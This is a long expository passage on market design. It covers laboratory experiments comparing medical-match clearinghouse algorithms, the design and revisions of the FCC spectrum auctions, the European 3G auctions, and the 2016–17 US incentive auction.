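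Firm 1 and Worker 1 match first. Firm 2 then belongs to two pairs with a product of 4, and the tie goes to the pair in which the worker gets a first choice. So Firm 2 gets Worker 6, and Worker 2 ends up at Firm 4. Firm 2 earns $5.70 in the experiment and Worker 2 earns $5.20. Deferred acceptance would have matched them with each other, and each would have earned $14.90.

Either of them could have prevented this by ranking the other first, which would have reduced the product of their rankings to 2. If both do so, the product is 1 and they are certain to match, whatever anyone else submits. A consultant and a student can therefore privately agree to match months in advance and use the clearinghouse only to register their agreement.

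These deals make things worse for people who haven't made one. Suppose a consultant and a student rank each other fourth, and everyone they prefer has already made a private deal, so they are now each other's best available partners. The product of their rankings is 16, so the consultant may instead be matched with his fifteenth choice if that student ranked him first, for a product of 15. He then has good reason to make his own deal the following year. By the time Newcastle abandoned its scheme in 1981, up to 80 percent of participants were listing only a first preference.

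This reasoning explains the failure without assuming a shortage of students, but it doesn't show that the algorithm alone would have caused it.

### Changing only the algorithm

Kagel and Roth built a small market in which they could change the algorithm and keep everything else the same. They recruited students, and occasionally staff, from two universities in Pittsburgh. Each session had twelve people, six acting as firms and six as workers. Half of each side had "high productivity" and half "low". People earned about $15 for matching with a high partner, about $5 for matching with a low one, and nothing if they didn't match. Variations of up to $1 in each person's payoffs gave people different favourites.

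Each market ran for three periods. Matching cost each partner $2 in the first period, $1 in the second and nothing in the last. A firm could make only one offer per period, so when two firms made offers to the same worker, at least one of them failed to match in that period. This made it risky to wait for the last period. The costs were too high to be worth paying for a slightly better partner of the same type, but small compared with the roughly $10 that a high type lost by matching with a low type.

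Every session began with ten markets that had no clearinghouse. In the next fifteen, participants still unmatched in the last period submitted ranked lists to an algorithm. Three sessions used the Edinburgh version of deferred acceptance and three used the Newcastle rule, with identical instructions. After each market, all participants saw which types had matched and when.

Early matching grew while there was no clearinghouse. It cost the twelve participants a total of $5.46 per market in the first five markets and $7.74 in the next five. If all of them had matched in the first period, it would have cost $24. The cost fell as soon as the clearinghouse opened. This initial drop was about the same under both algorithms because subjects had only the experimenters' description of what the algorithm would do, but the two groups diverged after that.

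| Average per market | Deferred acceptance | Newcastle rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of early matching, markets 21–25 | $1.74 | $6.14 |
| Fall in that cost since markets 6–10 | $6.40 | $1.20 |
| High–low pairs while the clearinghouse was open | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Pairs who preferred each other to their matches, markets 21–25 | 1 | 3 |

There were only three sessions with each algorithm, but the difference in final costs is large and statistically significant. Because the sessions differed only in the algorithm, the algorithm must have caused the difference in this market. That makes it much more plausible that the algorithm also mattered in Newcastle, whatever else was going on there.

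The subjects' behaviour also fits the explanation. Low types had mainly feared not matching at all. Both algorithms largely removed that danger, and low types almost stopped going early as soon as either was introduced. High types still had to worry about ending up with a low partner, which happened regularly under the Newcastle rule. In the last ten markets under that rule, every high firm still unmatched in the second period made an offer, and high workers accepted nearly all of them. Under deferred acceptance, about 60 percent of such firms made offers, and the workers accepted about half.

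### How a market moves to a new system

The experiment also recorded behavior that field data can't easily show, because people who break a market's rules tend to hide it. After his British study, Roth had supposed that most participants would want to avoid the cost of going early and would try a new clearinghouse. Its algorithm would then succeed or fail depending on their experience with it.

But the subjects playing firms kept making early offers after the clearinghouse opened, and those playing workers kept accepting good ones. Some subjects entered the clearinghouse by accident, because too many early offers went to the same workers and left others unmatched. Under deferred acceptance, they usually did well there and became more willing to wait. From the twentieth market onwards, high-productivity workers refused every first-period offer, although firms were still making them. Kagel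 and Roth concluded that organisers who usually concentrate on employers might do well to pay more attention to workers.

### When a bad match costs less

Before these six sessions, Kagel and Roth had run five others in which a match between two high types paid $5 less. A high type who ended up with a low partner therefore lost about $5 instead of $10. The costs of going early were the same.

In those sessions, the difference between the algorithms largely disappeared. High types cut back sharply on early matching as soon as either clearinghouse opened. Early matching then did not increase significantly under the Newcastle rule or decline significantly further under deferred acceptance. The Newcastle rule still mismatched about one pair per market, but the people affected had a smaller expected loss from waiting, about $0.83 compared with $1.67 in the main sessions.

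So the experiment supports the claim that an unstable clearinghouse is more likely to fail when participants lose a lot from its mismatches compared with what they would lose by avoiding them, but not the simpler claim that unstable clearinghouses fail. To apply this to a real market, a designer would need rough estimates of both losses, which the laboratory can't provide.

### The unstable schemes that survived

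The Cambridge and London Hospital schemes still needed an explanation. Their algorithms gave points for each ranking and chose the matching with the highest total. In the London scheme, a first choice was initially worth 20 points, a second choice 14 and a third choice 9. Suppose there are three consultants and three students, and two of the possible pairs rank each other first. Matching both pairs earns 80 points, but if the two people left over rank each other third, they add only 18, for a total of 98. Breaking up one of the first-choice pairs may allow two matches worth 34 points each, which would raise the total to 108, so the algorithm would break up that pair.

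That makes private deals less reliable than in Newcastle, because two people who list each other first may still not match. But Roth suspected that social pressure had more to do with the schemes' survival. These were the two smallest markets, and each served a single medical school. Students could refuse their assigned posts, but an official at one of the schools said this would be "considered pretty bad form".

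In *On the Survival of Some Unstable Two-Sided Matching Mechanisms*, Ünver tested whether the algorithm itself could be responsible, since participants might learn to adjust their lists well enough to get nearly stable matches without early deals. He ran nine sessions at the University of Pittsburgh with a design much like Kagel and Roth's, three each with deferred acceptance, the Newcastle rule and the London rule.

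Deferred acceptance again did best. In the last five markets, early matching cost $1.77 more per market under the Newcastle rule than under deferred acceptance, and $0.97 more under the London rule. Both differences were significant only at the 10 percent level, but the Newcastle result is more convincing than its significance level suggests because it repeats what Kagel and Roth found. The London and Newcastle rules didn't differ significantly in the cost of early matching. The London rule produced by far the most mismatches, with about 30 percent of matched people getting a partner of the other type.

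Ünver's experiment did not replicate one of Kagel and Roth's findings. In its sessions with deferred acceptance, high firms stopped making early offers before workers learned to refuse them. The advice to concentrate on workers therefore has weaker support than the comparison of the algorithms.

### Letting the participants learn for longer

Ünver then replaced the people with genetic algorithms. These programs start with a population of strategies, keep and recombine the ones that earn the most, and introduce occasional random changes. Over 25 markets, the length of a human session, the London rule again did worse than deferred acceptance, though better than the Newcastle rule. He then ran longer simulations, with 40 markets without a clearinghouse and 120 with one, which would not have been practical with twelve people in a laboratory.

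In the last 40 of those markets, the London rule did as well as deferred acceptance, with early-matching costs about five cents apart. Early-matching costs under the Newcastle rule remained about $1.20 higher. An earlier simulation study, Ünver (2001), had also concluded that a clearinghouse can succeed in the long run without being stable.

So the amount of learning reversed the conclusion about the London rule but not about the Newcastle rule. The London rule did better because the programs learned to manipulate it by submitting false lists that produced almost stable matchings. In a footnote to his lecture, Roth takes the earlier study to suggest that some kinds of strategic behaviour come more naturally to people than others, and that genetic algorithms with a wide choice of strategies might manipulate unstable rules more thoroughly than the human subjects did.

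It isn't obvious whether the short or the long version better represents the hospitals. The London Hospital ran its match twice a year in 1974 and 1975. At that rate, it would have run about sixty rounds in the nearly thirty years the match had survived when Ünver was writing, more than his subjects played and fewer than his programs did. Consultants could learn from year to year, but each class of students was new. Ünver concluded that he had found nothing in the algorithm to explain its success in the short run, and that someone still needed to test Roth's social explanation in the laboratory.

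### Testing a design that nobody has used

Kagel and Roth could compare their results with what had happened in real clearinghouses, but designers of a new kind of market have no such record. The US Congress required an independent evaluation, partly by experiment, of the auctions in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells spectrum licences. The company Cybernomics compared the existing format, in which bidders compete for many licences at once but bid on each separately, with one that accepts package bids. A package bid is a single offer that wins either a whole set of licences or none of them.

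When licences were worth more together than apart, the package auction gave better results, though it took much longer to finish. This shows that package bidding can work, and that it can beat separate bidding under the conditions the experimenters set up. But the experimenters chose what the licences were worth to each bidder. The FCC can't learn from their result how strongly real telephone companies' licences complement each other, or how those companies would bid after months of preparation with hired advisers.

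The test is still worth running because a failure in the laboratory is a useful warning. According to *FCC Auction Design*, a Knowledge Problem blog post about this research, experimenters like to point out that people can learn from their mistakes more cheaply in the laboratory than in the field.

### Can students stand in for doctors?

Sceptics have long asked why anyone should care how students play an artificial game for small sums of money. *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics* (Samuelson, 2004) discusses this objection using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the first player will offer at most a penny and that the second will accept. In experiments, the most common offer is half, and a player who tries to keep two-thirds or more runs a serious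 risk of rejection.

Many economists at first blamed the laboratory setting. Experimenters responded by changing the features that seemed artificial. They raised the stakes, ran experiments in other countries, made the players more or less anonymous, and gave them more experience. Some of these changes affected behaviour, but none reliably produced the predicted result. Samuelson concludes that people can usually find a reason to dismiss a single experiment, but not such a large and varied collection.

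There are far fewer matching experiments, and both sets of human subjects came from Pittsburgh. The worry about stakes has a different answer here, because doctors had already behaved the same way when their careers depended on it, in markets with hundreds or tens of thousands of positions. Kagel and Roth reproduced that behaviour with six positions and a few dollars. An experiment whose result has no counterpart in the field, such as the package-bidding comparison, lacks this support.

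Even so, only the direction of the effect carries over to real markets. Samuelson suggests that testing whether behaviour changes with conditions as a theory predicts is often more useful than testing whether it matches the theory exactly. The early-matching costs of $1.74 and $6.14 depend on payoffs that the experimenters invented, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much early hiring a stable algorithm would prevent in Newcastle.

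A reviewer of Kagel and Roth's paper raised the more specific objection that the slow transition might be a product of the experiment, because the subjects knew little about the algorithm and better-informed participants might behave quite differently. Kagel and Roth replied that participants in real markets usually get only a summary too, and that economists had taken a long time to work out the strategic properties of these systems.

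This is a fair reply for medical students in the 1970s. But the instructions also told subjects that the procedure made it a good idea to rank their choices by payoff, which isn't safe advice for anybody under the Newcastle rule. Someone who analysed the rule properly could see the advantage of a private deal at once, without first getting a bad match. Such participants include firms with paid advisers or software that can rehearse thousands of rounds. A session of fifteen markets with students is little guide to how fast they would find such a deal, or what else they would find.

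## Writing detailed rules and revising them: the spectrum auctions since 1994

Companies that buy radio spectrum pay advisers, and in the United States the advisers started work before the auction rules were written. In August 1993 Congress authorised the FCC to auction spectrum licences and gave it a year to begin. The agency had never run an auction. It hired the economist John McMillan to advise its staff and asked for public comments, and the main bidders hired game theorists to write theirs.

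In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase proposed selling the spectrum, but the government gave it away for most of the century. Until the early 1980s it chose between applicants at hearings, which could take years. It then tried lotteries, and the prospect of a windfall attracted nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. Nobody knew how much an auction would raise. Chakravorti, Sharkey, Spiegel and colleagues (1995), in *Auctioning the Airwaves*, cite one official estimate of $1.3 billion to $5.7 billion and another of $12.6 billion.

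The first sale opened on 25 July 1994. By then the FCC had taken comments and replies, chosen rules it hoped would survive a court challenge, and hired contractors to write software for a new kind of auction. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, in *The Greatest Auction in History*, list eight basic choices the designers had to make, two of which shaped all the others.

### Selling all the licences at once

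The first question was whether to take sealed bids, as governments usually do. Nobody knows what a licence for a new service is worth, and the highest bidder is likely to be one who has overestimated it, a problem economists call the winner's curse. A sensible bidder allows for this by offering well below its estimate. If bidders can watch each other's offers rise over many rounds, they learn what their rivals think the licence is worth and can bid with more confidence.

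Estimates can be badly wrong even so. Roth followed one paging licence that sold for $80 million in the 1994 auction, changed hands for $20 million in 1999, and fetched less than $3.6 million after its owner went bankrupt. (He points out that a fall in price doesn't prove that the winner's curse caused it.)

Open bidding makes collusion easier to sustain, because bidders who have agreed to keep prices low can see at once if one of them cheats and can punish that bidder in the next round. The designers knew this but, according to McAfee and colleagues, didn't expect organised conspiracy to be a problem.

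The second choice was whether to sell the licences one after another, which most of the economists initially favoured. But a company bidding for Los Angeles wants to know what San Francisco will cost, and in a sequence it has to guess. The order also helps some firms more than others. Proposals included largest to smallest, smallest to largest, east to west and west to east, and the supporters of a sequence never agreed on an order. Selling dozens of licences a day would also have forced companies to make billion-dollar decisions within a day.

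Preston McAfee, working for Airtouch Communications, and Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, working for Pacific Bell, proposed selling all the licences at the same time. Under their design, bidding takes place in rounds. In each round, a bidder can raise the price of as many licences as it likes, by at least a minimum percentage. Everyone then sees the highest bid on each licence, and the next round starts from those bids. Bidding stays open on every licence until nobody wants to raise the bid on any of them.

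Under this closing rule, a bidder that is outbid on one licence late in the auction can switch to a similar licence that had seemed settled, because bidding on that one is still open.

Internet auctions later provided evidence of how much closing rules matter. Auctions on eBay ended at a fixed time, while those on Amazon couldn't end until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Roth and Axel Ockenfels found that bids bunched near the end on eBay but not on Amazon. The sites differed in other ways, but a laboratory experiment that changed only the ending rule produced the same difference.

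### Making bidders bid

When every licence stays open, each bidder would like to wait, see what the others will pay, and then pick the best bargains, but if they all wait, nobody bids.

Milgrom and Wilson's solution was the activity rule. Each bidder starts with eligibility for a certain volume of licences, which the FCC came to measure by multiplying the amount of spectrum by the area's population. In every round, the bidder must be active on a given share of that volume, either by already holding the highest bid on a licence or by placing a new bid. If it falls short, it loses eligibility for the rest of the auction.

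Suppose the required share is 80 percent and, for simplicity, population is the only measure. A bidder eligible for licences covering 10 million people must be active on licences covering 8 million. If it is active on only 6 million, its eligibility falls to 7.5 million, because 6 million is 80 percent of 7.5 million, and it can't later bid for all 10 million. A bidder that stays inactive soon loses the right to bid.

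The first auctions raised the required share in three stages, from 33 percent to 67 and then 100. A low requirement lets bidders move easily between licences while prices are still forming. But if the requirement stayed at a third, bidders could together keep eligibility for three times the spectrum on sale, with each holding the high bid on a third of what it wanted. Nobody would then have to make a new bid, and prices would stop rising while demand still exceeded supply.

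A requirement of 100 percent makes switching harder. Suppose a bidder wants any six adjoining licences and rivals outbid it on three. It can move those three bids elsewhere, but it still leads on the other three and may have to buy them.

The FCC also had to decide by how much each bid must exceed the last. Halving this increment roughly doubles the length of the auction, so Milgrom calculated how much efficiency is lost by keeping it large. A large increment can keep a licence from the bidder who values it most only if that bidder's value is less than one increment above the runner-up's. The probability of this is roughly proportional to the increment, and the resulting loss is at most one increment. The expected loss is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the increment, so even increments of 10 percent reduce efficiency by only about 1 percent.

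Most of the economists found this persuasive, but the FCC and the companies remained wary. The FCC instead used a rule that varied the bid increment with the amount of competition in earlier rounds.

### The exposure problem

The hardest question was how to handle complements. Suppose a bidder values two licences at 200 million dollars together but only 50 million each on their own, and the price of each reaches 80 million. The pair would cost 160 million, less than it is worth to the bidder, so the bidder has good reason to stay in.

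Then a rival starts raising the price of the second licence. The bidder still leads on the first at 80, and adding the second would raise the value of its holdings from 50 to 200, so it should be willing to bid up to 150 for the second. If the rival goes higher, the bidder gives up and pays 80 for a licence that is worth 50 to it alone, a loss of 30.

This is called the exposure problem. A cautious bidder can avoid it by never offering more than 50 for either licence, but then two rivals who each value one licence at 60 will win both, even though the pair is worth 200 to the bidder and only 120 to the rivals.

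The designers reduced the problem in several ways without eliminating it. Selling all the licences at once let a bidder follow the prices of every licence it wanted. Two-way paging needs one frequency for the central transmitter and a quieter one for the handset's weak signal, so for the first auction the FCC sold the two frequencies as a single licence. Bidders could also withdraw a winning bid if they paid a penalty.

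McAfee and colleagues say the second sale of paging licences best illustrates how the format works. The sale included thirty licences, covering six frequency bands in each of five regions. Bidders put together complete national sets in four of the bands, and similar licences sold for similar prices. This is good evidence that bidders could assemble the sets they wanted, although these licences were unusually easy to substitute for each other.

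### Three changes after early sales

When Roth wrote in 2001, the FCC had run more than two dozen auctions in this format and had made many small changes to the rules. Three of the changes dealt with bidder behavior that the designers' models did not include.

A model treats a bid as an offer to pay, but bidders in the FCC auctions also used bids to threaten rivals. Licences had three-digit numbers, and bidders could choose the last three digits of a six-digit bid, which made little difference to the price. Suppose you want licence 417 and a rival keeps outbidding you for it. You bid $562,417 on a licence where the rival leads. The rival looks up the number and understands that you will keep raising its costs until it leaves 417 alone. Such messages work because other bidders can see them, so outsiders can find them too. Roth cites work by Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz that documents these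 threats in detail. In 1997 the FCC began to accept bids only in preset increments.

The new rule stopped bidders from sending coded messages, but they could still punish each other. In an Australian spectrum auction, one bidder wanted five adjoining licences, and a spoiler punished it without any code by repeatedly bidding on the middle one. Hiding bidders' identities makes such punishment harder, because bidders can't be sure whom they are punishing.

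The FCC had also seen in Australia what could happen if bidders were free to withdraw. Australia's sealed-bid sale of satellite television licences required no deposit, and if the winner withdrew, the licence passed to the next-highest bidder. One newcomer submitted many bids at different prices, then withdrew them starting with the highest. According to McAfee's slides, *Auction Design for the Real World*, winning bids fell from A$212 million to A$117 million and from A$177 million to A$77 million.

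The FCC therefore required deposits, and made anyone who withdrew a bid pay the difference if the licence then sold for less than that bid. This stopped the Australian trick, but bidders began using withdrawals to signal to each other. In the second paging auction, only one licence sold at a price out of line with similar ones, and the cause was a withdrawal after a failed attempt to game the sale. The FCC later limited withdrawals.

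Congress had told the FCC to spread licences among a wide variety of applicants, including small businesses, so the FCC let some applicants pay in instalments. The auction models had not included the possibility of bankruptcy. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either 100 or 20, with equal probability. A bidder who pays in full at the start should offer no more than the average, 60. A company that pays later and has nothing else to lose can offer 90, because it makes 10 if the licence is worth 100 and defaults if the licence is worth 20. Bidders who are ready to default will therefore outbid those who intend to pay.

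In the C block auction of mobile-phone licences, all the major bidders defaulted and declared bankruptcy. The FCC stopped letting bidders pay in instalments in 1997, but that didn't settle who owned the licences already sold. Roth thought putting the spectrum to use might take new legislation or a court ruling.

Bidders had exploited two of the FCC's concessions at its expense. The FCC had allowed withdrawals to help bidders left with only part of a package, and instalment payments to help small firms. Signals appear in the record of bids while an auction is still running, but a winning bid from a company that will default looks the same as any other until the payments stop.

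### Bidding for packages

Package bids win either every license in the package or none, which solves the exposure problem directly. Economists had suggested them before the first FCC auction, but the agency rejected them for two main reasons.

One difficulty was the number of possible packages. Ten licences can form 1,023 different packages, and thirty can form more than a billion. After each round, the auctioneer has to find the combination of bids that brings in the most money, and in the worst case no computer can do this in a reasonable time. With so many packages, bidders could also get around the activity rule by "parking" their bids on packages that had little chance of winning.

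The other reason was that small bidders might fail to cooperate, which designers called the threshold problem. Suppose a national company offers 100 for the East and West licences together. One local firm values East at 60, and another values West at 60. Together they would pay up to 120, so they ought to win. But their combined bids have to beat 100, and each would rather the other paid more. If each offers 45 and waits for the other to raise its bid, the national company wins with 100 against their 90.

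Computer studies later showed that finding the winning bids is usually manageable when most bidders bid on only a few packages. At the 2000 conference where Cybernomics presented its experiment, Milgrom proposed a compromise that limited each bidder to 12 packages, and the FCC adopted it for an auction it planned to hold in 2002.

Lawrence Ausubel and Milgrom also contributed new theory, analysing a package auction in which bidders make the lowest permitted bid in each round on whichever package would be most profitable at current prices. Roth explains that this works like deferred acceptance, with the seller holding the best combination of offers until better ones arrive. If the licences are substitutes, bidding this way is a dominant strategy. But sellers want package bids when licences are complements, which is one of the conditions under which this result can fail.

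Roth expected the FCC to lift the 12-package limit as it gained confidence, but the FCC became more cautious. It postponed the sale, and when it auctioned licences in the same band in 2008, it allowed package bids on only one block, and only for packages it had defined. Companies in other sales still had to manage their exposure. Bulow, Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, list exposure among the main difficulties of bidding in a large auction and explain how economic analysis can help a bidder deal with it.

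The FCC used a newer format to sell licences in its 2016–17 incentive auction. *A Computational and Experimental Examination of the FCC Incentive Auction* compares it with the older simultaneous format. The newer format needed fewer rounds in simulations, but it consistently reduced efficiency and revenue both in the simulations and in an experiment with human subjects.

### Ascending auctions in Europe

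In 2000 and 2001, nine European countries auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks. Most used ascending auctions. The blocks of spectrum were very similar, but the results varied enormously. Klemperer (2001) gives the figures in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*.

| Country | Date | For sale | Bidders at the start | Revenue per head (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | March–April 2000 | 5 licences | 13 | 650 |
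| Netherlands | July 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | 170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 12 blocks | 7 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 12 blocks | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | November–December 2000 | 4 licences | 4 | 20 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | 4 licences | 3 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 4 licences | 3 | 45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 4 licences | 5 | 95 |

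Klemperer argues that the designs differed mainly in how well they attracted bidders and discouraged collusion. Ascending auctions can do badly at both. A weak company knows that a stronger one can always top its bid, so it may not bother to enter. In a sealed-bid auction, the strong company has to guess how much it needs to offer, and if it tries to get the licence cheaply, the weak one may win.

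Britain had four existing mobile operators and at first planned to sell four licences. Its advisers feared that nobody else would enter an ascending auction, so they designed a hybrid in which prices would rise until five bidders remained, who would then make sealed bids. The hybrid performed extremely well in laboratory experiments. Then it became possible to sell a fifth licence. Since no company could win more than one licence, a newcomer was certain to win one, so the government switched to an ordinary ascending auction, in which nine newcomers took part.

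The Netherlands copied the British rules but had five operators and five licences. The strongest outsiders made deals with the existing operators instead of competing with them, and the only newcomer to enter was Versatel, a weak bidder. Versatel dropped out after a rival threatened to sue it for damages if it went on bidding. Despite having little competition, the auction lasted 306 rounds, according to Eric van Damme, who studied it.

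In Switzerland, the number of bidders fell from nine to four in the week before the sale, partly because the government allowed bidders to combine. The government had also set a very low reserve price, the lowest price it would accept. It tried to change the rules, but the remaining bidders argued successfully that it was legally obliged to keep the original ones, and they paid little more than the reserve price. Britain had kept the right to cancel its auction in such circumstances.

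### How good is the European evidence?

An obvious alternative explanation is that 3G licences lost value. A price index of European telecom shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions, and nearly halved again before the Danish one. This accounts for much of the difference between 2000 and 2001. Denmark did well to get 95 euros per head, since by 2001 analysts expected only about 50.

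It doesn't account for Switzerland. Five days before the planned start, the Swiss regulator was still predicting revenue of about 400 euros per head. When the number of bidders fell to four, the share price of Swisscom, one of the four, jumped. By one estimate, the rise implied that investors now expected bidders to pay 570 euros per head less than before. The margin of error is 320 euros either way, but even the low end of the estimate is more than ten times what the auction raised.

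The timing of Klemperer's argument also supports it. A draft of *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2000), dated 21 June 2000, about two weeks before the Dutch auction began, warns that ascending auctions are especially vulnerable to collusion and deterred entry. The Dutch press quoted his prediction that few newcomers would enter. As the British government's principal auction theorist, Klemperer had an interest in how people judged the British design, but he made this prediction before he could know the Dutch result.

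Germany fits the argument less well. It used an ascending auction with only seven bidders, and raised nearly as much per head as Britain. Klemperer attributes this to mistakes by the largest companies, which kept pushing prices up without driving anyone out, then settled for what they could have had much earlier. He may be right, but other economists explain the bidding as rational. Some bidding also included signals like those in the American auctions. Vodafone-Mannesmann ended several bids with the digit 6, which observers took to mean that it wanted the auction to end with six winners. The FCC had blocked this kind of signal three years earlier.

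Austria copied the German design a few months later. Before the sale, Telekom Austria, the largest operator, said publicly that it would be satisfied with two of the twelve blocks if the others behaved similarly. There were six bidders, so each could take two blocks, and they stopped bidding soon after the auction opened.

Bidders learned from one auction to the next. In Britain they found out which companies were strongest and how expensive it was to compete with them. By the next sale, some had formed joint ventures and others had given up. Each government that copied the British design therefore faced better-informed bidders, even if it kept the same rules. Denmark's sealed-bid auction attracted a newcomer, which won a licence, but bidders had not yet had a chance to learn how to bid in that format.

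### What made the auctions succeed?

Economists, historians and philosophers have disagreed about who should get the credit for the American auctions. Some of the designers make only modest claims for theory. In *Analyzing the Airwaves Auction*, McAfee and McMillan (1996) list policy questions that auction theory helped to address, such as whether bidding should be open and whether to allow package bids, but they conclude that its real value lay in developing intuition. In their view, simple models that isolated one effect were useful. Complicated models captured more of reality but relied on special mathematical assumptions, and it was hard to tell which results came from those assumptions.

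Weisman (2020), in *Auction Theory e Ingeniería Económica*, goes further and argues that pure theory played little more than a heuristic role. In his view, it can show that some designs are impossible and suggest others to try, but designers need other kinds of knowledge to choose between them. Nobody used a theorem as a blueprint for an auction. McAfee and colleagues would agree with that last point, since they too say that the economists' job wasn't to prove a mechanism optimal.

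"Heuristic" seems too weak a word for the activity rule, though. Before anyone had run such an auction, Milgrom and Wilson worked out from the bidders' incentives that everybody would want to wait, and they wrote a specific rule to prevent it. In his argument about increments, Milgrom estimated the rough size of an effect as well as its direction. It is hard to show how much either the rule or the argument contributed. The FCC used an activity rule from the start, so it has no comparable auctions without one. The experiments with eBay-style deadlines support the reasoning behind the rule, but in a much simpler setting.

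Others give more credit to experiments. Guala (2001), in *Building economic machines*, examines laboratory testing alongside game theory in his history of how the FCC designed, tested and launched the auctions. Morett (2019), in *How To Build An Auction Machine*, attributes part of their success to the practical knowledge of experimental economists. One reason to take this claim seriously is that no model of bidding specifies what the software must do or what a bidder should see on the screen, so people have to build these things and watch someone use them. Knowing which rules the FCC changed because of a test would help in weighing this claim against the case for theory. Experiments provided some evidence on package bidding, but companies and their advisers went on arguing about what it meant for real auctions.

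A third group of explanations concerns the bidders' influence. In *A tale of two auctions*, Nik-Khah (2008) uses the FCC's archives to argue that commercial funding determined how much economists took part and what they contributed. He also complains that most available accounts come from participants, who take credit for the results but say little about exactly what they did. This worry is reasonable, since McMillan advised the FCC, and McAfee and Milgrom worked for bidders.

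McAfee and colleagues maintain that academic economists were generally unwilling to defend a client's goals against the public interest. They mention one clear case of self-interested lobbying. MCI, the only major telephone company with no spectrum, strongly supported a single national licence, which most of its rivals couldn't have bought because of ownership limits. Roth, discussing package bidding, leaves it to "a more careful historian" to check whether economists' positions matched the interests of the firms that paid them. A historian could check this in the filings, which record who proposed what and on whose behalf.

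Hong Kong is a clearer example of bidders changing a design. According to Klemperer, it planned a sale much like Denmark's, but the existing operators successfully lobbied for an ascending auction. Four bidders then entered for four licences.

Klemperer (2002) argues that most auction theory matters less in auction design than collusion and behaviour that drives competitors out or keeps them from entering, the problems any industry regulator would recognise. His evidence is the best in this dispute, because several countries used nearly the same rules with different numbers of strong bidders and he stated his prediction in advance. But that evidence is about why some auctions raised so much more money than others. It does little to show whether the activity rule or the simultaneous format helped the right companies get the right licences.

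The FCC's own revisions often can't settle such questions, because several things changed at once. In the first paging auction, the FCC gave small businesses and other favoured bidders a 25 percent discount on their bids, and they won none of the licences. In the second, it raised the discount to 40 percent, and they won every licence for which it was available. But they had also had more time to prepare, and some appear to have been new companies set up to collect the discount. McAfee and colleagues say they can't tell which change made the difference.

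Congress and most European governments mainly wanted the licences to go to the companies that could make the best use of them, and revenue is also an imperfect measure of that. A high price can be a sign that the licences went to those companies, but a monopolist can also raise more money than a competitive seller by holding back supply. To measure efficiency directly, a researcher would need to know what each licence was worth to the losers as well as the winners, and companies don't publish those figures. Klemperer found no obvious inefficiency in the European results, but he says he can't assess whether the auctions assigned the spectrum efficiently.

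## Simulating an auction too complex to solve: the 2016–17 US incentive auction

In a simulated auction, researchers choose what each licence is worth to each bidder, so they can measure efficiency directly. The designers of the FCC's incentive auction also had reason to rely on simulations because no computer could have worked out the best result for the whole country, even if every bidder had told them its true values.

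The auction moved frequencies from television to mobile internet services. Broadcasters held the frequencies that wireless companies most wanted, as the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden explains in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), his published lectures. In 2012 Congress authorised the FCC to buy some of them back and resell them. The FCC had to run a "reverse auction", in which stations offered to give up their broadcasting rights, and a "forward auction", in which wireless companies bid for the freed spectrum. In between, it had to fit the stations that stayed on the air into fewer channels.

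Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal advised the FCC on the auction's design, which they describe in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (2017). The United States and Canada had 2,993 stations, and 2.7 million constraints kept pairs of them off the same or neighbouring channels. The auction ran from March 2016 to March 2017. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FCC paid $10.1 billion to 175 stations, of which 145 went off the air and 30 moved to a lower frequency band. The auction cleared 14 channels, or 84 MHz of spectrum. Wireless companies paid $19.6 billion for 70 MHz, and the FCC left the rest for unlicensed use.

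### What a station owns

Congress had to decide what the stations owned before anyone could design the auction. Leyton-Brown and colleagues use an example of three stations in a line to explain why this mattered. North and South are far enough apart to both broadcast on channel 4. Central lies between them and uses channel 3; on channel 4, it would interfere with both.

Suppose a wireless company would pay up to 100 for channel 4 along the whole line, and the North and South stations are worth 20 each to their owners. If each station has a right to its present channel, the company needs both owners to agree. Once South's owner has agreed to take 20, North's agreement is worth 80 to the company, and North's owner may hold out for nearly that much. South's owner can reason the same way. Together they may demand almost 160, which is more than the company's limit of 100, and the sale falls through.

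Congress instead gave each station the right to reach its existing audience on some channel, not necessarily its current one. The FCC can then buy out Central and move North and South to channel 3. This makes Central a competitor to North and South, although it has never used channel 4.

### The descending clock

The obvious choice for the reverse auction was a Vickrey auction, which extends the second-price auction to many items and is also strategy-proof. The FCC would pay a station the greatest total value of other stations that could stay on the air if it left, minus the greatest total value of other stations that could stay if it kept broadcasting. Milgrom and Segal (2019) point out in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* that with 2,000 stations, a 1 percent error in one of these totals changes the price by 20 times the value of an average station. Nobody could calculate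 the totals exactly for the whole country, even with weeks on powerful computers.

The FCC used a descending clock instead:

1. It gives each station a "volume", which increases with the number of people the station reaches and the number of stations it might interfere with. The station's price is its volume multiplied by a base price, which starts at $900 and falls. The largest volume was 1,000,000, so the highest opening price was $900 million.
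2. Before cutting a station's price, the FCC runs software to check that the station could still have a channel, along with every station that has already left the auction or never entered it.
3. If the software finds room, the FCC lowers the price. The station either accepts the new price or leaves for good and stays on the air.
4. If the software finds no room, the FCC freezes the price, and the station sells at that price.

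Suppose only channel 3 remains for the three stations. North is now worth 30, South 20 and Central 80, and their volumes are 1, 1 and 2. Central leaves the auction when the base price falls to 40, because its price is then 2 × 40 = 80. Central stays on the air and takes up channel 3, so the FCC buys North and South for 40 each.

If Central is worth only 55, North leaves first, at a base price of 30. Central then no longer fits on the channel, so its price freezes at 60. South can still share the channel with North, so its price keeps falling until it leaves too. The FCC has bought a station worth 55, when it could have cleared the channel by buying two worth a combined 50. Milgrom and Segal show that no choice of volumes avoids such mistakes for every set of values, so a designer needs to know how large the mistakes are likely to be.

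### Finding room for one more station

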